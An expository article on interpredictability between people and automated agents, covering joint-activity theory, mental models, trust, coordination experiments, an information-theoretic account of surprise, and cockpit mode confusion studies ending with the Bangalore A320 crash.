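# Interpredictability, Predictability and Legibility in the Behavior of Automated Agents

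## People and machines in joint activity

Interpredictability is the condition in which each partner in a shared task can forecast the other's actions well enough to plan its own. The idea is part of the study of teamwork, but engineers and psychologists also apply it to people who work with autopilots, robots, automated cars and software that acts for its user. The subject includes both how people interpret a machine's behavior and how the machine forecasts theirs. Predictability is how well an agent's behavior matches what a given observer expects, and legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the agent's goal from the behavior seen so far.

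*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) repeatedly uses the relay race as a simple example of coordination between people. The runners must pass the baton within a limited stretch of track while both run as close to full speed as they can, so the waiting runner starts accelerating before the baton reaches her. She predicts her teammate's approach by watching his speed, how ragged his form looks and whether a competitor is moving up, and she may start more slowly if he is tiring. He counts on her to be moving when he arrives. A coach cannot time the exchange for them, because instructions about the exact moment would only add confusion.

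### What makes an activity joint

The handoff is a small piece of joint activity. Klein and colleagues take this idea from Herbert Clark's 1996 study of conversation and extend it to relay racing, driving in traffic and coaching football. Their two criteria for joint activity are that the parties intend to work together and that what each does depends on what the other does.

The intention has to be mutual, and each party has to know that it is. Klein and colleagues illustrate this with a two-car convoy, an example they simplify from a 1991 paper by Cohen and Levesque. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his house, so he can follow her. Suppose a third person arranges this and Bob is unsure whether Alice agreed. When she turns down a string of side streets, he may conclude that she is lost and stop following her, and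 she will circle back to look for him. If he makes one wrong turn, she may conclude that he now knows the way and drive off. If they had agreed on it together, Alice would drive more slowly from the start, avoid weaving through traffic, and pass up a shorter route that is hard to follow.

Joint work differs from parallel work in that the participants' actions are interdependent. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and combine the halves at the end are working in parallel, as are two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms. Army units on related missions are also working in parallel, even if they follow a common timetable, when nothing one unit does alters what another does.

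Neither criterion requires a shared final goal. Motorists on a highway have separate destinations and never meet, yet each depends on the others to signal, follow the rules and not stop without cause. Such activity is held together by a usually unspoken agreement to take part and to do one's share of the coordination. Klein and colleagues call this agreement the Basic Compact.

Interdependence also comes in degrees. In *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work alongside people, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) distinguish "hard" dependencies, without which the job cannot be done at all, from "soft" ones, which only help the partners do it better. A robot that can lift 50 pounds has a hard dependency on its human partner when the load weighs more. If the same robot sometimes fails to recognize a coffee mug, it has a soft dependency on a person who can make it more reliable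 by pointing the mug out. Their example of a guide dog shows how one dependency can create another. A blind person needs the dog to navigate, and working together creates a new need, for the person to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, an autopilot relieves the pilot of steering but creates the new job of instructing and watching the autopilot.

### Three requirements

Klein and colleagues hold that joint activity goes well only if the partners meet three requirements.

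- Interpredictability: each party can predict the others' actions with reasonable accuracy, and keeps its own actions predictable enough for them to do the same.
- Common ground: the partners share knowledge, beliefs and assumptions on which they can rely.
- Directability: one partner can change what the other is doing as conditions and priorities change.

Common ground allows the incoming runner to shout only "stick." Some of it comes from before the activity, through training, conventions and the partners' knowledge of each other's habits. More comes from what they have done together so far, and the rest from the current scene, such as the positions of the pieces on a chessboard. The partners need not know the same things, and specialists on a team usually do not. Klein and colleagues treat common ground as a process in which people keep testing, updating and repairing their assumptions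 about what the others understand, because common ground erodes as the situation changes.

A cockpit example in the same paper shows how two partners can lose it without a word. A pilot programs the altitude limits for a descent into the flight computer. Air traffic control then moves the landing to another runway, and the pilot enters the change. A human copilot would keep to the altitude limits, because the new runway doesn't affect them. The computer deletes them, and the only sign is that two indications disappear from the display.

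The pilot can still re-enter the limits, which is an example of directability. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) say that users need both observability, to see what an automated agent is doing and what it will do next, and directability, to redirect it. Johnson and colleagues use the term directability broadly, to include explicit commands and task assignments but also suggestions or warnings that lead the partner to act differently. It applies in both directions, so a robot's warning to its operator counts too.

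### What counts as an automated agent

In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on when people rely on machines, Lee and See (2004) define automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". They use "agent" to mean automation or another person that actively interacts with the environment on someone's behalf. An automated agent is then a machine or program that does this. Examples include an autopilot that holds the heading and altitude a pilot has set, a robot arm that plans its own path to a part and hands the part to a worker, and a car that steers itself through traffic.

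Language-model agents are the newest kind of automated agent. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a program that runs code. The model writes instructions for these tools, software carries them out and returns the results to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A user may ask an agent to fix a computer program and let it choose every step.

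Whether any of these machines can meet the first criterion, the intention to work together, is open to dispute. William Clancey argued in 2004 that real collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets the collaborator have a project of its own, and that "assistant" is the right word for software agents. Klein and colleagues agreed that no automation existing or in prospect at the time could enter fully into the commitments people make to each other, but they kept the vocabulary of teamwork because it helps designers avoid unpleasant surprises. That reason is practical and does not rebut Clancey's argument. The dispute matters little for prediction, because a pilot has to forecast what the autopilot will do whether or not it intends anything, and can use its settings in place of an intention. But people can take less for granted with a machine, since a human partner who gives up on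 a task will normally let the others know, while a machine gives notice only if someone has built it to.

### Mental models

People predict a machine's behavior from some idea of how it works. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, defines a mental model as "a representation of some domain or situation that supports understanding, reasoning, and prediction". A mental model can be wrong and still guide behavior. Gentner's example is the household thermostat, which Willett Kempton studied in the 1980s. Some of the people he interviewed believed that it works like a gas pedal, so that a higher setting makes the furnace heat harder. In most homes the furnace runs at a constant rate and the thermostat only sets the temperature at which it stops. Kempton also looked at records of household thermostat settings. Some families changed the setting twice a day, as the correct model implies,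 while others adjusted it constantly and pushed it to extremes, which wastes fuel but would make sense if the thermostat worked like a gas pedal. Another researcher had collected the records, so Kempton could not tell from them which belief any one family held.

In *Mental Models*, Norman (1983) describes watching people think aloud as they solved arithmetic problems on several kinds of calculator. Though all of them had reasonable experience with their machines, they pressed the clear button several times before each problem, even on calculators that did not need clearing. Some said that a press does not always register. Norman concluded that most people have incomplete, unstable models of their devices and mix up similar machines. He also thought the extra presses made some sense, since one cautious rule that works on every calculator saves people from having to remember how each one differs.

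Norman's notation distinguishes several things that are easy to confuse. The designer of a machine, *t*, has a conceptual model of it, *C(t)*, which ought to be accurate and complete. The user develops a mental model, *M(t)*, through use. A researcher studying the user's expectations can only construct a model of that mental model, *C(M(t))*, and must test it by observation and experiment. A robot that plans its movements around what a bystander will expect likewise relies on a model of the bystander's mental model. If the robot's model is wrong, its movements will mislead the bystander.

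### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help her reach her goals when she is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. Reliance is a behavior, such as switching on the autopilot, accepting a recommendation or leaving the machine to work alone. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behavior. People tend to rely on automation they trust, but reliance also depends on other factors, including workload and confidence in one's own skill. An operator who trusts a system may have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

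Researchers use the word "trust" for different points on the chain. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is an intention, while Lee and See define it as an attitude. *Trust Us* compares these two definitions, the most cited in research on trust in AI, and concludes that they fit together, because a person forms the intention to rely by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. The distinction matters for reading experiments because a questionnaire measures an attitude, while a count of how often operators hand over control measures behavior, and a change in the machine's design can affect one without the other.

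Trust can also be too high or too low for what the machine can do. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They call such inappropriate reliance misuse. The opposite failure, disuse, occurred in paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Increasing trust is therefore not always an improvement. Predicting a machine's behavior is also different from trusting the machine. A driver who knows that a lane-keeping system fails on wet roads can predict its behavior very well and will switch it off when it rains.

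### Cost functions and updating on evidence

Work on predictable machines often uses the mathematical idea of a cost function, a rule that gives each possible course of action a number, with lower numbers for better courses. A planning program looks for the course with the lowest total. Suppose a robot arm's cost function adds one point for each centimeter traveled and 50 points for passing close to a person's hand. A direct path of 60 centimeters that passes close to the hand scores 110, while an 80-centimeter detour that avoids it scores 80, so the arm takes the detour. An observer who knows the rule will expect this, but one who assumes that robots take the shortest path will not, even though the arm has done exactly what its designers specified.

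To update a probability on evidence is to revise how likely one thinks something is in proportion to how well it accounts for what one has just seen. Imagine a motorist who knows that of every 1,000 cars on a stretch of road, 200 leave at the next exit. The car ahead moves into the right-hand lane. If 180 of the 200 leaving cars do that, and 240 of the 800 others do too, then 180 of the 420 cars that make the move are leaving, and the probability rises from 20 to about 43 percent. Now the car slows down. If 144 of those 180 cars slow at this point and only 48 of the 240 do, the probability becomes 144 out of 192, or 75 percent. Bayes' rule states the same arithmetic in general form:

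P(goal | behavior) = P(behavior | goal) × P(goal) / P(behavior)

Here P(goal) is the probability of the goal before the observation, and P(behavior | goal) is how often an agent with that goal would behave that way. A cost function is one way to estimate P(behavior | goal). If an observer assumes that an agent seldom takes high-cost routes, each stretch of a robot arm's path is evidence about which of two objects the arm is reaching for.

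## Why each partner must anticipate the other

A relay runner who starts to accelerate before the baton reaches her is predicting where her teammate will be a moment later. Klein and colleagues argue that joint activity in general depends on each partner predicting the other in this way. Their argument can be divided into four statements.

1. What each partner should do depends on what the other does.
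2. A partner often has to choose before the other's action is visible, and so must forecast it.
3. The forecasts will be good enough only if the other behaves in ways that people can forecast.
4. Each partner must therefore be predictable as well as able to predict.

The opening statement says that partners depend on each other, which is part of the definition of joint activity, and few people would dispute that erratic behavior is hard to predict. It is less clear that partners have to predict each other's behavior at all, or that both have a duty to do so.

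Klein and colleagues ask partners to predict each other's actions with a "reasonable degree of accuracy", including how long each action will take, how much skill it needs and how difficult it is. A relay runner who knows that her teammate is about to hand over the baton, but misjudges the moment by half a second, may still miss the exchange.

### When a forecast is worth acting on

Suppose Ana and Ben have agreed to meet outside a railway station that has two exits, and neither has a phone. If Ana sets off now and picks the exit that Ben picks, the outcome is worth 10 points to her. If she picks the other one, she loses 5. She can also stand on the footbridge until she sees which way he goes and then follow him, which makes her late but is worth a sure 7. Let *p* be the probability that her forecast is right. Setting off early is then worth, on average,

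10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

and this is more than 7 only when *p* is above 0.8. A forecast that is right three times out of four is worth 6.25, so Ana does better to wait. One that is right nine times out of ten is worth 8.5.

The 80 percent comes from the prices. If a match gains *g*, a mismatch costs *c* and waiting is worth *w*, moving early pays when

*p* > (*w* + *c*) / (*g* + *c*)

If Ana's train leaves soon and waiting is worth only 1, she should act on any forecast that is right more than 40 percent of the time. If she loses 25 by choosing the wrong exit and waiting is still worth 7, she needs a forecast that is right more than 91 percent of the time. The relay runner's situation is like Ana's when she is in a hurry, because waiting for the baton means starting from a standstill. Two people who revise a document over a month gain almost nothing from a forecast, because each can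 read the other's changes before making any.

Partners can often wait instead of forecasting, so it is too strong to claim that they must forecast. Forecasting becomes more valuable as the losses from delay grow. But the 7 from waiting is sure only if Ben sets off. If he is standing on another footbridge, watching for Ana, neither of them moves. Ana can do without a forecast of Ben's exit only because she has already forecast that he will go first.

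Continuous mutual adjustment is another substitute. Klein and colleagues describe two waltz dancers who read each other's changes in posture and body pressure and respond almost instantly. Neither has to know the next ten steps, but the method requires very quick responses and fails as soon as the partners cannot sense each other.

Commands and messages work over greater distances but can go wrong at more points. Herbert Clark, whose study of conversation supplied the idea of joint activity, said that the recipient of a message has to attend to it, perceive its contents, understand it and act on it. Klein and colleagues apply this to an email about a paper that two people are writing together. A virus may have disabled the recipient's mail system, or the recipient may open the message in a hurry, see its topic and never read the details. Messages also take up attention. Their chapter cites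 a 1998 study by Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt of aviation accidents in which interruptions played a part. For example, air traffic controllers asked for information while pilots were working through a checklist, and the pilots then left out critical steps.

A fixed protocol removes most of the need for partners to talk. Laboratory staff who handle crime evidence follow a strict procedure, so each knows what the others have done and will do. The drawback is rigidity, since even a careful plan will sometimes need changing as the work goes on.

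Klein and colleagues call the effort of organizing joint work its coordination costs. Commands and protocols require such effort and replace some forecasting, but they also depend on coarser forecasts. An order helps only if the person who gives it can count on the other to carry it out, and a protocol helps only if people follow it. The claim about forecasting therefore holds in a weaker form. Partners always have to forecast something about each other, but how much, and in what detail, depends on how much effort the alternatives take.

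Both partners must predict and be predictable when both have to adapt as they go. If one partner is steady and has no reason to change, only the other needs to predict. For example, if Ben always uses the north exit out of habit, Ana only needs to know his habit, and Ben doesn't need to think about her. Similarly, a pilot can work with an autopilot that holds a set altitude, even though the autopilot does not predict what the pilot will do. But if workers close the north exit, Ben has to choose again, and what he expects Ana to do begins to matter.

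### Where forecasts come from

Klein and colleagues give shared scripts as one source of interpredictability. A script lets people form expectations about how and when others will act, and it also makes inaction informative. If a fire department requires anyone who sees a fallen power line to report it by radio at once, a firefighter who hears no report can infer that her colleagues have not seen a fallen line. The inference can be wrong if they overlooked the line or their radios failed. It is weaker with a machine, which may have no sensor for the thing in question.

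Long experience together is a second source of predictability, because it gives skilled teams shared knowledge and their own ways of coordinating. A shorter 2004 article by most of the same authors notes that bureaucracies with high staff turnover make up for the lack of shared experience with explicit procedures designed in advance. A written procedure lets a newcomer predict what a colleague she has never met will do, but only in situations its writers anticipated.

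People also predict what others will do by assuming that others see events as they do and would react as they would. Klein and colleagues consider this reasonable in many settings but less powerful than imagining the situation from the other's position. A driver who sees a child at the roadside may expect the truck ahead to slow down, because she would. If she pictures the view from the truck's cab, she may realize that a parked van hides the child from the truck driver.

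Strangers on a highway have no history with each other, so they rely on rules and signals. Brake lights and turn signals show an action or an intention, and some drivers pump the brakes before slowing to alert the car behind. A driver rushing someone to the hospital can turn on her emergency blinkers to warn others that her actions are less predictable than usual. They can then leave her more room, even though she is no easier to predict.

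### How conventions stop a regress

Ana's best exit depends on which one Ben will take, and his depends on which one he expects her to take. To predict his choice, she has to predict what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end. More careful reasoning does not favor either exit, because "we both expect north" and "we both expect south" are each consistent at every level.

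The regress stops when each partner has a reason, independent of the chain, to expect one exit. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed in 1960 that people who cannot communicate look for an option that stands out, called a focal point. *Communication and action predictability* (Woźniak and Knoblich, 2022) gives the example of two people who have agreed on a time to meet but not on a place, and who both head for a well-known landmark such as Karl's Church in Vienna. A focal point need not be famous, since a place where the same two people have met repeatedly also works.

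Klein and colleagues list four devices that help partners anticipate each other. Partners can make an explicit agreement. They can follow a convention, meaning a rule or custom that exists outside the present task. They can follow a precedent they set earlier in the same activity, as when a surgical team settles partway through an operation on what counts as adequately sealing a vessel. Or the situation can make the next move obvious, which Klein and colleagues call salience. Their example of an email exchange between two co-authors shows several of these devices. One writer proposes a phone call, and by convention the other replies promptly. Earlier calls about the paper went to the office, so both expect this one to go there too, and the caller asks for a cell phone number in case that expectation is wrong. Neither mentions the paper, because their recent dealings have made it the obvious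 subject.

A convention persists because each person's conformity gives the others a reason to conform. If people in Ana's town use the north exit 95 percent of the time, going north is worth 9.25 to her, more than waiting is worth. The same is true for Ben, and when both go north they confirm the custom. If people follow the custom only 60 percent of the time, going north is worth 4 and both do better to wait, so the custom will tend to die out. In a town where waiting is worth only 1, that weak custom would still be worth following. A convention settles which option people expect, but that option may be a poor one.

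### Experiments on making oneself predictable

If people need to be predictable to a partner, they should behave more regularly when they work with one. Vesper, van der Wel and colleagues (2011), in *Making oneself predictable*, tested this with pairs of people who chose between two key presses in response to each signal. In two experiments the partners tried to press at the same moment, and in a third they tried to press one directly after the other. In all three, participants' timing varied less when they worked together than when they did the task alone, and the pairs whose timing varied least were the best coordinated. When two people did separate tasks side by side, steadier timing did not go with closer coordination.

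Two people can press at closer to the same time if each makes their own timing steadier, without reacting to the other or knowing anything about the other's current action. Suppose their press times vary independently around the same average, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. The gap between their presses will average about 113 milliseconds. If each person halves their standard deviation, the average gap also halves, to about 56 milliseconds.

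The same arithmetic complicates the evidence from the correlation between lower variability and smaller gaps, because steadier people will tend to be closer together whether or not either of them is trying to help. The better evidence of a strategy is that people became steadier when they moved from working alone to working with a partner. *Response Coordination Emerges in Cooperative but Not Competitive Joint Task* makes the correlation look weaker still by citing an earlier experiment in which pairs did two independent tasks at the same moment and lower variability also went with smaller gaps. That result does not fit easily with the claim that the link appears only when partners intend to coordinate.

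A follow-up, *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability* (Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues, 2013), tested whether people move more steadily to compensate for not seeing each other. Twelve pairs of students took part, each student with a screen and a mouse. Each moved a cursor from a "spaceship" to a "planet" around a belt of asteroids, and the partners had to arrive within 400 milliseconds of each other. In one condition a cardboard partition hid the partner and the partner's display, and in the other both were visible. A tone sounded whenever either player reached the planet, so even hidden partners could learn from one trial to the next.

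Partners moved faster and varied less in their times when they could not see each other. In this hidden condition, variation predicted the gap between their arrival times even after controlling for speed, but speed did not predict it after controlling for variation. When partners could see each other, neither measure predicted the gap. Because faster movements also tend to vary less, Vesper and colleagues think people sped up to become more consistent.

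The researchers then shuffled one partner's trials, so that each arrival was paired with an arrival from some other trial. The gaps between arrivals widened in both conditions, but more in the visible one. People who could see their partners had evidently been adjusting to them on each trial. Those who couldn't had relied more on being consistent across trials, which works about as well whichever trials are paired.

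Vesper and colleagues expected people to coordinate better when they could see their partner, but the average gap was about the same in both conditions. This bears on the claim that partners must forecast each other's actions, since people seem to switch between watching their partner and being predictable depending on what is available, and either worked in this task. However, twelve pairs are too few to establish that the two methods are equally good. The analysis also treated the 24 students as separate cases, although the two members of each pair shared the measured outcome.

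Choosing what to do is a different problem from choosing when to do it. Woźniak and Knoblich studied the first problem with a game of rock, paper, scissors in which partners had to pick the same object. They kept data from 20 pairs, who played 216 rounds and learned after each one only whether they had succeeded. In every round the computer blocked one object for each player, independently and at random, so nobody could choose rock every time. The pairs also played a competitive version, in which one player tried to match and the other tried to win under the usual rules.

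The researchers measured predictability by the entropy of a player's choices, which is highest, at 1.585 bits, when the player picks all three objects equally often. Because one object is blocked each round, the lowest possible value is 0.918 bits. A player reaches it by sticking to a ranking, such as rock whenever it is available and paper otherwise. Players were more predictable and matched more often in the cooperative game than in the competitive one. Rock was the favorite, at 42 percent of choices in the cooperative game.

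If both players follow the same ranking perfectly, each picks rock two-thirds of the time and paper one-third. They therefore match with probability 4/9 + 1/9, or about 56 percent, compared with 33 percent by chance. Neither can do better, because neither knows which object the computer has blocked for the other. Ana, who needs a forecast that is right more than 80 percent of the time, would still wait. Even a partner whose rule one knows completely may be hard to forecast if the rule depends on something only the partner can see.

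Talking removes that limit. Each player can choose two of the three objects, so at least one is always available to both, and players who can say what is blocked can match every time. When Woźniak and Knoblich let partners communicate freely in a later experiment, the partners did not try to be more predictable. In another experiment, which allowed only minimal communication, the successful pairs became more predictable and also invented a way to signal. People used predictability as a strategy only when they had no better way to coordinate.

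Shared tasks do not always need close timing. In *Beyond Synchrony*, Wallot, Mitkidis and colleagues (2016) recorded the hand movements and heart rates of pairs building model cars, and less synchrony between the partners was an advantage in this more complicated task. This does not count against predictability, because two people assembling a car have to do different things at the same time, and each can predict the other well without moving in step.

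People also divide the work unequally. In an example from the review *Joint Action*, two people carrying a sofa come to a closed door, and the one nearer the door opens it while the other briefly takes more of the weight. *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?* cites studies of joint grasping in which a leader made her movements less variable to help a follower predict them. These studies support the objection that the duty to be predictable need not fall equally on both partners.

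### The demand on machines

"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" (2004) lists mutual predictability as the third challenge for designers who want automated agents to work as members of a team. An agent must be reasonably predictable and reasonably able to predict what others will do. It should not act capriciously or where its partners cannot observe it. People can often infer how a human teammate is thinking from how they themselves think, but this seldom works with a machine. The article also suggests that more adaptable agents may be less predictable. Researchers work on the machine's ability to predict people when they train programs to coordinate with them.

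The experiments on steadiness involved human partners, but one study suggests that some of the benefit remains when one partner is not a person. In *The role of predictability in cooperative and competitive joint action*, one person pressed a key and a second person then pressed another as quickly as possible. When the first person wanted a fast response, they timed their presses much more predictably than when they wanted to slow the second person down, and the second person responded faster. When a schematic hand on a screen replaced the first person, predictable timing affected the second person's speed in much the same way.

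That result concerns only the timing of a simple action. In the cockpit case from the previous section, the flight computer deleted the pilot's altitude limits after a change of runway. It would do so every time, but that regularity did not help a pilot who did not know the rule.

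## Predictability: by whom, of what and how far ahead

The pilot did not expect the deletion, but the engineers who wrote the flight computer's software could have forecast it. Whether the computer was predictable therefore depends on the observer. Predictability is a relation between an agent, an observer and a question about what the agent will do. A claim that an autopilot is predictable is incomplete unless it names an observer and a question.

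An observer may want to know what goal an agent is pursuing, which action it will take next, when it will act, what result it will reach or under what conditions it will fail. Someone who can answer one of these questions may be unable to answer the others. Researchers who study robot motion narrow the question by assuming that the observer already knows the goal.

Whether an agent is predictable also depends on how far ahead the observer is looking. Forecasts often get worse over longer periods. A pedestrian can tell that an approaching taxi will stop at the red light, but not where it will be in an hour. Sometimes the longer forecast is easier. A commuter cannot say whether her train will brake in the next ten seconds, but she is fairly sure that it will reach the terminus by nine.

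### Four cases

People often use "predictable" as if it meant deterministic, consistent, reliable or accurate. These properties can all come apart from predictability.

A deterministic machine always produces the same output from the same inputs and internal state, but it can still baffle its crew, as the flight computer did.

An observer may be unable to predict individual events but able to predict their total quite well. Nobody can predict single rolls of a fair die correctly more than one time in six on average, but anyone who knows the odds can say that 100 rolls will add up to about 350, and that the total will fall between 316 and 384 about 95 percent of the time.

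A ticket machine that always takes the passenger's money and never prints a ticket has zero reliability, the degree to which repeated runs succeed, but perfect consistency, the degree to which repeated runs take the same actions. A passenger who knows about it goes straight to the counter, so she loses less to this machine than to one that fails now and then without warning. Accuracy, or how often a machine's output is correct, is also distinct from predictability. If a program reads 95 percent of handwritten postcodes correctly but its mistakes follow no visible pattern, a clerk has to check every envelope. If another program reads only 80 percent correctly but fails only on crossed sevens, the clerk can check just the postcodes that contain them.

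In the last case, a chess master plays a beginner. The beginner cannot foresee the master's moves, since anyone who could always foresee them could play as well as the master. Yet the beginner can predict the result with near certainty. The master may also open differently in every game and still win them all, which makes her reliable but not consistent.

### Surprise as variability plus error

These cases mix two sources of surprise. An agent may vary in what it does, as a die does, or the observer may misunderstand the agent, as the pilot did. Information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty, has a measure that separates the two.

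The surprise of an event is log₂(1/*q*), where *q* is the probability that the observer gave it beforehand. An event to which she gave a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, one at a quarter carries 2 bits, and one that she thought certain carries none. Let *p*(*x*) be how often the agent takes action *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the observer assigns to it. Her average surprise is then

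average surprise = entropy + divergence

Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ [1/*q*(*x*)] = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ [1/*p*(*x*)] + Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

Entropy, which Woźniak and Knoblich measured in their rock, paper, scissors players, depends only on the agent's variability. Divergence measures the error in the observer's model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the observer's probabilities match the agent's actual frequencies.

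Suppose an agent does A 90 percent of the time and B the rest. Its entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, which is the average surprise of an observer who knows these odds. An observer who thinks the odds are 50/50 averages 1 bit, of which 0.53 comes from her mistaken model. One who expects A only 10 percent of the time averages about 3 bits, of which about 2.5 come from her error. Both mistaken observers could learn the true frequency by watching the agent, which would bring their averages down to 0.47. To get any lower, either the agent must become steadier or the observer must learn something that helps her predict when B will occur.

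The flight computer's behavior has no entropy given everything it takes into account, so the pilot's surprise comes entirely from errors in his model. An observer who knows the odds of a fair die has 2.58 bits of surprise at each roll, all of it from the die's entropy. A beginner who thinks the master is equally likely to make any of 20 moves has 4.3 bits of surprise at each move. If he correctly gives her a 99 percent chance of winning, he has an average of only 0.08 bits of surprise about the result.

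Surprise in bits does not measure danger, since an equally unexpected turn gets the same score at cruising altitude and just above the ground. An overconfident observer can also have infinite surprise, if an event happens that they gave a probability of zero. Real observers seldom state probabilities, so most studies count wrong answers or ask people how often they are surprised.

### Modes in the cockpit

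Airliners offer the longest record of deterministic machines surprising trained people. An automation surprise happens when a machine does something that its designers built it to do but its operator did not expect. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied such events in the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can follow a planned route and altitude profile with little further help from the pilot.

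The pilot uses a keyboard unit with a small screen to type in a sequence of targets that define the flight path. He uses a panel of knobs and buttons to set single values, such as an altitude or a rate of climb. The active mode determines which of these values the system uses and how. In vertical navigation mode, it follows the typed altitude profile. In vertical speed mode, it holds the rate of climb or descent set on the panel. Short labels on one of the flight displays show which modes are active.

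Some mode changes follow a pilot's command directly. Others are indirect, and occur when the aircraft reaches a target or when the software prevents an unsafe condition. One indirect change goes like this:

1. The pilot selects vertical speed mode and dials in a steep climb.
2. The aircraft climbs at that rate and its airspeed drifts away from the target range.
3. To keep the speed safe, the system switches to another mode, called level change.
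4. The rate of climb changes sharply, though nobody has touched the controls.

A pilot has mode confusion when he is wrong about which mode is active or what it will do. He may then expect an action that never comes. In vertical navigation mode, for example, the computer calculates the point at which the aircraft should leave its cruising altitude. But as a safeguard, the aircraft will not descend below the altitude set on the panel, so the pilot must first dial in a lower one. If he forgets, the aircraft flies level past the calculated point and slows down.

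Suppose pilots forget the altitude setting on one flight in 20. A pilot who knows this rate but does not look at the panel has an average surprise of 0.29 bits about whether the descent will start. If he is instead 99.9 percent sure that it will, his average surprise is 0.50 bits. If he knows the rule and reads the panel, it is zero. The machine is deterministic in all three cases, but its behavior varies for someone who does not see the altitude setting, which accounts for the 0.29 bits. Training can correct the overconfident pilot's model and so lower his average to 0.29 bits. To remove the rest, he also has to look at the panel, or a display has to bring the setting to his attention.

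A crew described a case of this kind to Sarter and Woods. Air traffic control had told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but they did not change the cruise altitude they had typed in earlier. When they reached the displayed point for starting down, with all the right systems engaged, the aircraft stayed level. By the time they had worked out why, their airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. Once they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the calculated path, which triggered an alert at air traffic control and pushed the aircraft to its maximum speed.

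### Surveys of pilots

Such stories do not show how common surprises are. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. In a "glass" cockpit, computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft, but about 55 percent of those with more than a year's experience on it agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20 percent that there were modes and features they still did not understand. Wiener found that the pilots' most common questions about the automation were what it was doing, why it had done that and what it would do next.

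Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to 737-300 pilots at one airline and also asked for examples. They sent out 887 questionnaires and received 135 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. Of the pilots who replied, 45 percent agreed that there were modes or features they did not understand. The share was 54 percent among pilots new to glass cockpits and 11 percent among those who had flown one before. The gap was narrower for the statement about being surprised, with which 72 and 42 percent agreed. Experience with similar machines seems to improve a pilot's model, which is to be expected if much of the surprise comes from the observer's side, although only 19 of the pilots had that experience. Pilots who had a story to tell may also have been more likely to reply, so these figures are not reliable estimates for all the airline's crews.

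In 25 reports, pilots could not picture the descent path that the computer had calculated, so they could not always anticipate or understand what the aircraft did to follow it. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded, most often from vertical speed to level change. In 54 reports, the system had rejected what a pilot typed. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, and a format that one version accepted could fail on another. Each version was consistent, but the rules seemed to change for pilots who moved between aircraft.

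### Simulator studies

To see how pilots dealt with the system, Sarter and Woods observed ten crews training for the 737-300 and then ran an experiment. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown glass cockpits in airline service, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. The scenario included routine tasks and events based on the trouble spots from the survey. During quiet phases of the flight, an observer asked the pilots what the system would do next or in a hypothetical situation.

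Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse with unusual events. Before takeoff, they had to say how they would abort it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically, keeps driving the throttles toward takeoff thrust. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection. The other four included it, but one of them thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it.

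The pilots also had to say what would happen if they climbed too steeply in vertical speed mode, which causes the indirect mode change described above. All six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots failed to predict this. Seven of the 20 pilots knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked onto the landing signals, and only three knew every way.

To test whether pilots would notice a change, the experimenters in another event cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The matching symbols vanished from the display, but some pilots took several minutes to realize it, even though they were looking straight at the display.

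The scenario concentrated known difficulties in a single hour, so these failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary flights. They show that the same people can predict a machine's behavior well on everyday questions and badly on rare ones. Sarter and Woods also think the pilots were unaware of gaps in their knowledge, and that surveys therefore underestimate the problem. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterward. Pilots can keep such gaps for years by sticking to a few familiar methods, and weak feedback from the displays gives them little chance to discover their mistakes.

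The pilots' choices of mode suggest that keeping track of the machine is itself a burden. When they had to descend unexpectedly from cruising altitude, 11 of the 14 experienced pilots retyped the plan in the computer. They had time to do so at that height, and they said that switching to a simpler mode would make it harder to follow which modes and targets were active. At low altitude after takeoff, 13 of the 14 preferred a simpler mode they could set from the panel without looking down for long.

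### The Bangalore crash

In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. Sarter and Woods use the accident to illustrate an inadvertent mode change, citing a 1990 article by Lenorovitz rather than the official investigation.

The aircraft was in a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the system controls speed by pitching the nose up or down. The mode also ignores any altitude limits the crew has programmed. There are at least three ways to enter it. A pilot can select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob, or pull the speed knob while expedite mode is active. The pilot can also enter it by selecting a lower altitude when the aircraft is within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. According to Sarter and Woods, this third way contributed to the crash.

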